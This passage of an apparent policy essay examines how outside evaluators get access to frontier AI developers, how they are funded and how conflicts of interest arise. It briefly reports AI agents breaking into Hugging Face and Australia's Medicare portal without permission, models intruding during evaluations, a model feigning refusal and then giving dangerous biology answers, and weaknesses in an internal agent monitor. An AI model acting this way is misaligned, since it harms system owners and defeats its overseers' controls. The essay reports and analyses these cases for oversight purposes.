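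The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most damaging of these limits. If Transluce found an unreleased model behaving like the one that attacked Hugging Face, it could tell OpenAI's board but not the public. METR's terms at Anthropic, by contrast, allowed its public analysis to include scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could support the view that the underlying pace of progress had not changed. A ban like the one on Transluce would have kept the unreleased models' scores out of METR's public analysis.

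Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's managers cannot hide a finding from the people who oversee them. But Transluce would still be asking one part of OpenAI to correct another, and outsiders may never learn how the committee responded.

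The critics' prediction about narrowing may already be coming true. On December 4, less than three weeks after Apollo announced its pilot, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI took the agreed work to include only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this could leave Apollo without a definitive result. OpenAI had promised models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power.

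Apollo Research could complain in public because it had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions, which it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce used the same right to say that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This right lets evaluators make restrictions public, though it does not give them the missing evidence. It may also help them in the next negotiation. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but have not settled the details.

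### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can do with better terms. METR investigated how much AI is speeding up AI development, which matters because a company could lose the ability to supervise a process that keeps getting faster. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

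In the resulting report, published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is very unsure of this figure and would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On this measure, Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

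METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version without METR's agreement, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since METR was studying the danger of AI research going too fast. But outsiders cannot check whether each redaction was necessary for that purpose.

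METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does show readers what kinds of evidence are missing, in a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

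The missing evidence may be hard for readers to take on trust because, as METR explains, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about it. Another competent team could have reached a different estimate from the same material. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one, which may be right, but readers can't tell without seeing the evidence.

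Even so, the public learned something from the assessment that it could not have worked out for itself. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

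The public wording was defensible but made the threshold seem further away than it was. In a separate assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider limited to public documents would have had little basis for either judgement. The case is good evidence for Apollo's side of the argument.

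Critics of negotiated access can also point to a check that Anthropic dropped during the same eleven weeks. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic ended the check before METR reached a conclusion. METR could report that decision but could not complete the check, which would have given outsiders useful information about a company that promises to put safety first.

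Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers affected some judgement calls in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. In November it warned that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR criticised them anyway, but a smaller or newer group might be more cautious.

### Checking the evaluator's evidence

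In September, just after developers had promised to let evaluators in, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addressed how to ensure the results would be useful. Its distinction between access and evidence fits METR's assessment well. METR had access, but the public received METR's judgement and enough benchmark data to check part of it.

Access produces good evidence only if the evaluator can choose what to look at. Suppose a developer hands over 10,000 transcripts of its agents' work and the evaluator finds no sabotage in them. Sabotage is probably rare if the evaluator drew them at random from all the company's transcripts, but if the developer chose them, the result may reveal little beyond how it made the selection. Evaluators would also need to record how they obtained their sample, and someone else would need to be able to repeat the analysis.

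That second reader could be a parliamentary committee rather than the general public. After METR's report appeared, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that the company would not give the committee the full report or the omitted information (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

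Anthropic has a reasonable concern about giving trade secrets to a committee of politicians. It has less reason to refuse a government testing institute, which already handles secrets and employs people who could follow the analysis. AISI or CAISI could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. The public would then have a second team's judgement as well as METR's, without anything being released to competitors.

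A legislature could also compel the company to hand over the material. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, but it works best when lawmakers know what to ask for, and they could work from METR's table of missing evidence. So a voluntary visit can make a later subpoena more precise, even if the developer stays in control during the visit.

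The same problem affects repairs. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a three-week exercise at OpenAI had found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it patched those affecting the live system, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. Outsiders invited to look for faults should also be allowed back to check whether the company has fixed them.

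### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees know things that no evaluator would think to request, and some may be willing to talk without their employer's approval, but they risk losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had violated its rules for handling sensitive information. It later called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had acted after an investigation and had not punished them for raising safety concerns.

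The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling anything. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes their October 8 open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that the company's statements about the firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate in ways that, until last week," had been an integral part of working there.

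No public evidence shows which account is right. A company must be able to discipline staff who leak its secrets, or it could not protect its model weights. But even a justified dismissal could frighten employees who have a legitimate warning to give, particularly if they aren't sure what they are allowed to disclose. The embedded programme began six weeks later, with pre-approved lists of people Apollo may talk to freely.

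A whistleblower law can specify in advance who may receive an employee's report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It does not give the same protection to employees who report to a private evaluator. A law could close this gap by naming certain evaluators as lawful recipients if they meet security requirements and keep trade secrets confidential. These conditions would give developers less reason to fear that a report would reach a competitor.

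Whistleblowers can report only what they notice and understand. Some OpenAI employees saw the agents' first message board in May without realising where it would lead. As AI agents do more of the research, fewer people will be watching each piece of work, so some of the worst failures may happen with no one in a position to report them.

### Incidents that developers report late

Developers often also control the news of their accidents, which makes it harder for an outsider to judge them by their record. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

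The delay lasted at least two months, even though the victim was a national government with its own cybersecurity agencies. Any evaluator or insurer who assessed OpenAI in July would have had an incomplete record of its accidents. Victims can sometimes supply the missing information, as Hugging Face did when it announced the intrusion into its systems. But a victim must first detect the intrusion and then discover that an AI agent was behind it.

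Mandatory reporting would replace the developer's discretion with a deadline. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the deadline for incident reports as 15 days under California's law and 72 hours under New York's, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. If the law applied to the Medicare case, either deadline would be a great improvement.

California's reporting law might not apply, because its definition of a critical safety incident concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a data breach in which nobody was hurt doesn't count. The report would also go to California officials rather than to the operator of an Australian health portal. A simpler rule would cover more cases by requiring a developer whose agent enters someone else's system without permission to tell the owner within a few days, whatever the damage. Many countries already have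 similar rules for companies that lose customers' personal data.

A reporting deadline also depends on when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. A developer that rarely searches its logs could comply with the law while discovering few incidents. Regulators would therefore have to require regular searches as well as prompt reports, and let an outside team repeat some of the searches on a random sample of the logs. The team would again need access to the developer's records, but the law would require the developer to grant it.

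### Proving which model ran

Cryptography could remove the need for trust on one narrow point. An evaluator who tests a model in March usually has to take the developer's word that customers are using the same model in June. The developer may have retrained it or weakened a filter since then. With provable inference, each answer could come with evidence of which model produced it ("inference" is the technical term for running a trained model). It would work roughly like this:

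1. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
2. The evaluator tests the model that has this fingerprint.
3. When the model later answers a customer, the developer supplies proof that weights with the same fingerprint turned this prompt into this answer.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that anyone can check and that reveals nothing else about the weights. Producing one has usually taken far more computing power than producing the answer itself, which makes it impractical for every request to a large model. In another form of proof, a chip with a secure area signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded. This takes much less computing power, but the customer has to trust the chipmaker, which may be one of the developer's investors.

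Spot checks are a third possibility. The developer would record a fingerprint of every prompt and answer as it went along, so that it could not alter them afterwards. An inspector would then pick some at random and run them again on the registered model in a secure facility. If a share *f* of the answers came from a different model, the chance of finding at least one of them in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

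If the developer had swapped the model for 1% of requests, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of revealing it. If it had done so for one request in 10,000, 300 checks would have only a 3% chance, and the inspector would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Spot checks would catch a developer that gives the public a model other than the one tested, but could easily miss one that makes an exception for a single customer. The inspector also has to allow for small differences, because the same weights can give slightly different numbers on different chips, and a lightly altered model might pass as a result.

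Similar methods could have helped with a small part of METR's problem at Anthropic. If the company had fingerprinted its internal data beforehand, it could have proved that a published figure was correctly calculated from the data without showing anyone the data. The proof would not have shown that the data were complete, or helped with evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found hard to interpret.

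A proof of identity also doesn't show whether the model is safe, and it doesn't cover models that the developer never registered. The research models that attacked Hugging Face could have run without any fingerprint. An inspector could look for unregistered models by comparing the proofs with a cloud provider's billing records. If registered models and declared training runs accounted for only 70% of the chip-hours in a data centre, the inspector could ask what the other 30% were used for. A developer would have to agree to install such a system, or a law would have to require it, but once it was running, the developer could not quietly switch models for most of its customers.

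## Who pays the outside party, and does it change the findings?

An evaluator paid by a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. No published study seems to have measured whether this makes tests of frontier models more lenient, so the best evidence comes from pollution audits and bond ratings. Researchers have begun to trace who funds AI testing.

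### The evaluators behind 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. The researchers linked every evaluation in the cards to the organisation that ran it, then looked for that organisation's funders.

Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. Others conducted the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside groups recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and it is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

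The study can trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so developer money may be more common than it appears. System cards also leave out much outside work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a separate study of subjects such as bias and privacy, examined 248 third-party sources alongside 186 developers' reports. The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of their depth, since one long attack by a red team may reveal more than ten routine benchmarks. Tracing the funding cannot show whether it changed any results.

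Calling all outside testing "third-party" obscures which evaluators work under contract to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls such contracted testing "second-party" evaluation and reserves "third-party" for independent work. By that definition, some outside evaluations in system cards are second-party.

### What evaluators accept from developers

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models or both, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some decline, and no payment depends on the results. But the contract extracts OpenAI published call the assessor a "supplier", treat the supplier's work as OpenAI's confidential information, and require written approval before publication. The embedded programmes of 2026 have their own terms, but the older contracts show that a developer can pay for an assessment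 and also control its publication.

METR has the strictest funding rule. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier described a looser policy that allowed donations from these employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR's funding now comes from foundation and individual donations, support from AISI, and a small contract with the European AI Office.

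METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it use their models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* gives this free access as one reason METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". If a developer withdrew it, METR could buy access to the released models but not to the unreleased ones. Free access could be less of a favour if a rule required it. Fortune (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice already calls for developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access.

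Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Its donors are closer to the industry than METR's. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of November 3, 2026, had done no paid evaluations.

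Losing the Anthropic donors would cost Transluce almost a third of its income. They are individuals who may disagree with each other and with their employer, so the danger is smaller than if Anthropic itself had given the money. Still, many of them probably own Anthropic shares, and Transluce is about to assess Anthropic's main competitor. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose such funding alongside its findings. But the policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked there when they gave, so the 32% would not include a gift from someone who had left a month earlier with valuable shares.

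Apollo Research thinks developers should pay. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for fair market value because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The second rule is a good one because a general grant, unlike a fee, isn't payment for a defined piece of work and can buy goodwill. But an evaluator that depends on fees still needs developers to hire it again, which could make it reluctant to report findings they dislike.

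Contracts can also delay disclosure. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, lists its clients on its *Support us* page, though it may omit engagements under $30,000. The list includes OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch acknowledged the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from doing so earlier. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

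Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors with investors to satisfy, and it could gain far more than a fee. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might sell itself to a developer is badly placed to judge that developer in public. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, which is fair because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

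Evaluators sometimes criticise a company that pays them. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, while the OpenAI Foundation was considering a large grant to another division of SecureBio. The testers still published their finding that the model would appear to refuse some dangerous biology questions and then give the answer through a closely related problem. The other division later received $17.2 million. This is encouraging, but outsiders cannot see when an evaluator has softened its wording.

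### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat compared auditors' reports with plants' actual pollution. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reform over two years in a sample of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to the reform, and the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

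The reform changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% did. So at least half of the plants were breaking the limit while their auditors reported that they complied. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented or adjusted them so that plants would pass.

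Auditors under the reform were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the difference was not just due to hiring more honest people. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants outside the reform, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

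Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of central payment from that of random assignment, the guaranteed fee or the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements may explain much of the result, because an auditor who expects a second reading has reason to be honest whoever pays. A reform that only moved developers' fees into a shared fund could achieve much less than the Gujarat reforms did.

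AI evaluations are also harder to check than pollution audits. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions within weeks and compare one number with a legal limit, but two competent teams may read the same transcripts of an AI agent differently. And Gujarat's regulator could punish the worst polluters, which gave those plants a reason to respond to honest reports. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can produce worthless reports, but weaker evidence about which remedy would work for frontier AI.

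### Bond ratings that the issuer pays for

Rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more closely than pollution auditors do, because they make judgements about the future. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which began charging bond issuers at different times. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P also began charging them in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred among bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had most to gain from being generous. A general change in S&P's methods would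 not easily explain this pattern. However, the study does not show that the new ratings were wrong, and S&P may have been too strict before.

Later evidence of inflated ratings is more dramatic but less informative about the cause. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds that banks divide into safer and riskier slices. A leading agency often gave its top grade to a larger slice than its own model justified, and the deals with the biggest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades. The issuers paid for these ratings, but that alone may not explain the inflation, because issuers of ordinary bonds also paid for theirs and the agencies may have misjudged a new product. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, provide more direct evidence on the effect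 of money. They found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business.

That last result is worrying for a market with only a handful of frontier developers, where each is a large client. But a favourable AI evaluation currently earns the developer little beyond some trust, whereas a top bond rating was worth a great deal to the issuer, partly because many investors could buy only highly rated bonds. The two cases would be more alike if governments gave legal protection to certified developers, as California considered doing. Mistaken AI evaluations would also take longer to discover than bad bond ratings, which defaults eventually exposed, because AI catastrophes are rare.

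### Philanthropy as a common cause

Donations let an evaluator operate without its client's money but can make it dependent on a few rich people. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the biggest funder in the field by far. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. If a donor of that size changed priorities, several evaluators could have to cut staff in the same year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay, estimates that AI safety already lost about $32 million a year in grants when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

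The essay's main complaint is about personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. According to the essay, Coefficient Giving recommends where roughly a third of AI safety funding goes. These ties are a good reason for disclosure but not evidence that a funder has softened a finding.

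On its fundraising page, METR answers the general concern by citing its "wide range of independent donors", and the supporters it names do not include Coefficient Giving. Having many donors protects METR if one leaves, but gives less protection against an interest that several of them share. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt took part. METR does not list its donors' current shareholdings. Any conflict is far less direct than that of a cloud company with a stake in a developer, but a "no developer money" rule does not cover it.

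Donors may also push in the opposite direction, since someone who gives because AI seems dangerous may be more impressed by an alarming report than a reassuring one. But METR has published reassuring conclusions, including its agreement that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so it evidently doesn't always tell such donors what they might want to hear. Donors also have a subtler effect on which subjects get studied, because evaluators will study the dangers their donors worry about.

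Public bodies are partly tied into this funding network. AISI funds METR, and Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, describes a $200,000 grant for Apart Research to run manipulation evaluations for the EU AI Office. A regulator and a nonprofit can therefore rely on the same kind of donor even when they look like two separate checks.

### Pooled levies, assignment and longer grants

Koivula and Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion at the top companies in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications and rotate assessors between companies. Assessors would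 also have a protected way to report interference.

The contributions look large enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and even the smallest contribution could pay for several a year. The shortage of qualified people would then limit audits more than money would. Control of the fund is a bigger concern. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. Companies that join voluntarily can also leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and a public authority could appoint the fund's managers.

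A regulator could assign the outside party while the developer still pays. This is closer to what happened in Gujarat and needs no shared fund, but it is politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities, but Congress reduced the plan to a study in the final law, and the regulator never adopted it.

With public grants, the developer would not pay the evaluator. The evaluator would then depend on a budget that ministers can cut, so grants work best when an independent body awards them and the money comes from several governments. Developers can also contribute to such funds. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI created for independent research. That money supports AI safety research, not tests of OpenAI's models, and a one-off gift gives researchers little financial security.

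The length of funding matters under all these arrangements. Open Philanthropy offered evaluation grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. An evaluator with a one-year grant must start looking for more money almost as soon as it has hired people, which makes a developer's contract harder to refuse. Five years of guaranteed funding would let it survive losing a client. But that guarantee would also protect an evaluator from the consequences of poor work, so the funder should set aside part of the money for a second team to repeat a random sample of its tests.

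## Shared staff, methods and tools between developers and their testers

An evaluator with secure funding may still be lenient with a developer because its staff have friends there or hope to work there. Conflict-of-interest rules can reduce this favouritism, but they don't stop an honest evaluator from missing the same danger as the developer, which can happen if both learned the same methods and use the same tools.

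### Ties between METR and the developers

In September 2026, companies and officials were looking for outsiders who could test AI systems credibly. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the top developers. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to those developers and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Gyges had made a similar complaint about METR's social closeness to Anthropic.

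Curi reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

METR published its report on August 26, and news of the appointment came two weeks later. Organisations often discuss such appointments for weeks before announcing them, so it would be more reassuring to know when the couple first learned he might get the seat. But METR openly disagreed with OpenAI in the report about the agents' motives, so the report doesn't look like an attempt to please the company.

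AI companies and safety officials reply to critics that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models, and that the research community has always been small and close-knit. Christiano, for example, led a research team at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR grew, and later became head of AI safety at the US government's testing institute.

The small pool of qualified people explains these ties but doesn't make them harmless. Testing organizations have good reason to hire people who have worked at a developer, because they know where the records are and which reassuring claims are weak. There is less reason to assign them to evaluate their former employer. Moves in the other direction are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may soften a finding long before leaving.

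Elon Musk suggested that developers in the United States and China review each other's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate faults or use the review to learn secrets. They also train their models in similar ways, so they may overlook similar faults.

### Conflict rules for evaluators and auditors

METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. Apollo's published rules cover money but not past or future jobs, and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers only current jobs.

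The United States is much stricter with the auditors of listed companies:

- An audit firm cannot audit a client whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on that client's audit for the firm within the previous year.
- Someone who moves from a client to the audit firm cannot take part in an audit of any period when they worked for the client.
- An audit firm loses its independence if someone on the audit team has a spouse on the client's board.
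- The lead audit partner has to hand over a client after five years and stay away for another five.

Under these rules, the person METR hired from Anthropic could have tested OpenAI's models but not worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which used data going back to March 2024. The Hugging Face investigator could have finished that report but not taken on more OpenAI work while Christiano sat on the board.

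Waiting periods are better at preventing job offers during an audit than at ending old friendships. Enron's chief accounting officer had moved there from its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about ten years before the company collapsed, so a one-year wait would have made no difference.

Evaluators could adopt most of these rules with little difficulty by barring people from work on one developer rather than from the whole field. A compulsory year away from a developer would be harder to adopt, because several generations of models could be released in that time and there are few replacements. An easier rule, which auditors already follow, would require staff to report talks about a job with a developer immediately and stop working on any assessment of it.

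### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

American aviation regulation relies on manufacturers' staff more than financial auditing rules would allow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays and manages them. The FAA has delegated work like this for decades, during which flying became much safer, so the practice isn't reckless in itself.

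Sharing staff between a developer and its testers failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest, and documented several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives had not passed important safety information to the FAA. Boeing also never told the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences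 of reporting it.

These employees had a formal duty to the regulator, but it was often too weak to outweigh pressure from their employer. In AI, their closest counterparts are the "sufficiently independent" internal assessors whom the Frontier Model Forum would accept. Those assessors would have even less protection, because no regulator appoints them. Embedded evaluators from METR or Apollo are in a better position because the developer doesn't employ them.

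The 737 MAX case is weaker evidence about friendships between staff at separate organisations. It involved missing information as well as divided loyalty, since the FAA did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual representatives and by protecting them from interference by their managers. AI developers could similarly let the employees who sign off a model's safety tests contact a government testing institute directly.

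### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Shared blind spots are a problem even among people with no loyalty to each other. The best-known evidence comes from software engineering. Designers of safety-critical systems have long hoped to cancel out programming mistakes by having separate teams write the same program. The computer runs every version and uses the output that the majority agree on. This works very well if the versions fail independently, because two of them will rarely be wrong about the same input.

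In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million.

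Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together.

Some joint failures would occur by chance. If the programs fail independently and have failure rates *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>27</sub>, the chance that none fails in a given case is

(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>27</sub>)

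The chance that two or more programs fail is 1 minus this figure and minus the chance that exactly one fails. With the measured failure rates, that comes to about 126 cases in a million, a tenth of the actual number. The gap is proportionally larger for three or more programs, which failed together in 704 cases, when fewer than one would be expected if failures were independent.

Having several versions still helped. Based on the published counts, a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs would fail at most about 37 times in a million on average, compared with about 700 times for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed only about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

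About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but comparing cosines can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as others. The most likely explanation is that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

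Most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not apply to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the pair wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

Proving that two testers' errors are independent is also very difficult. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. AI safeguards against catastrophe have the same problem, because nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to learn whether two testers overlook the same ones.

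### Tools that developers and testers share

Developers and evaluators share software as well as training. Many of them run their tests on Inspect, a free toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In June 2026 AISI announced it was also releasing parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. Widely used free software gets more scrutiny than private software and makes it easier for a second team to repeat a test. But if the software scores answers wrongly or restricts a model's tools by mistake, all its users get results that are wrong in the same way.

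A fault at one supplier can also affect many tests. The four intrusions that Anthropic disclosed all happened in Irregular's evaluations and involved models from an early Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5, so replacing the model did not remove the fault.

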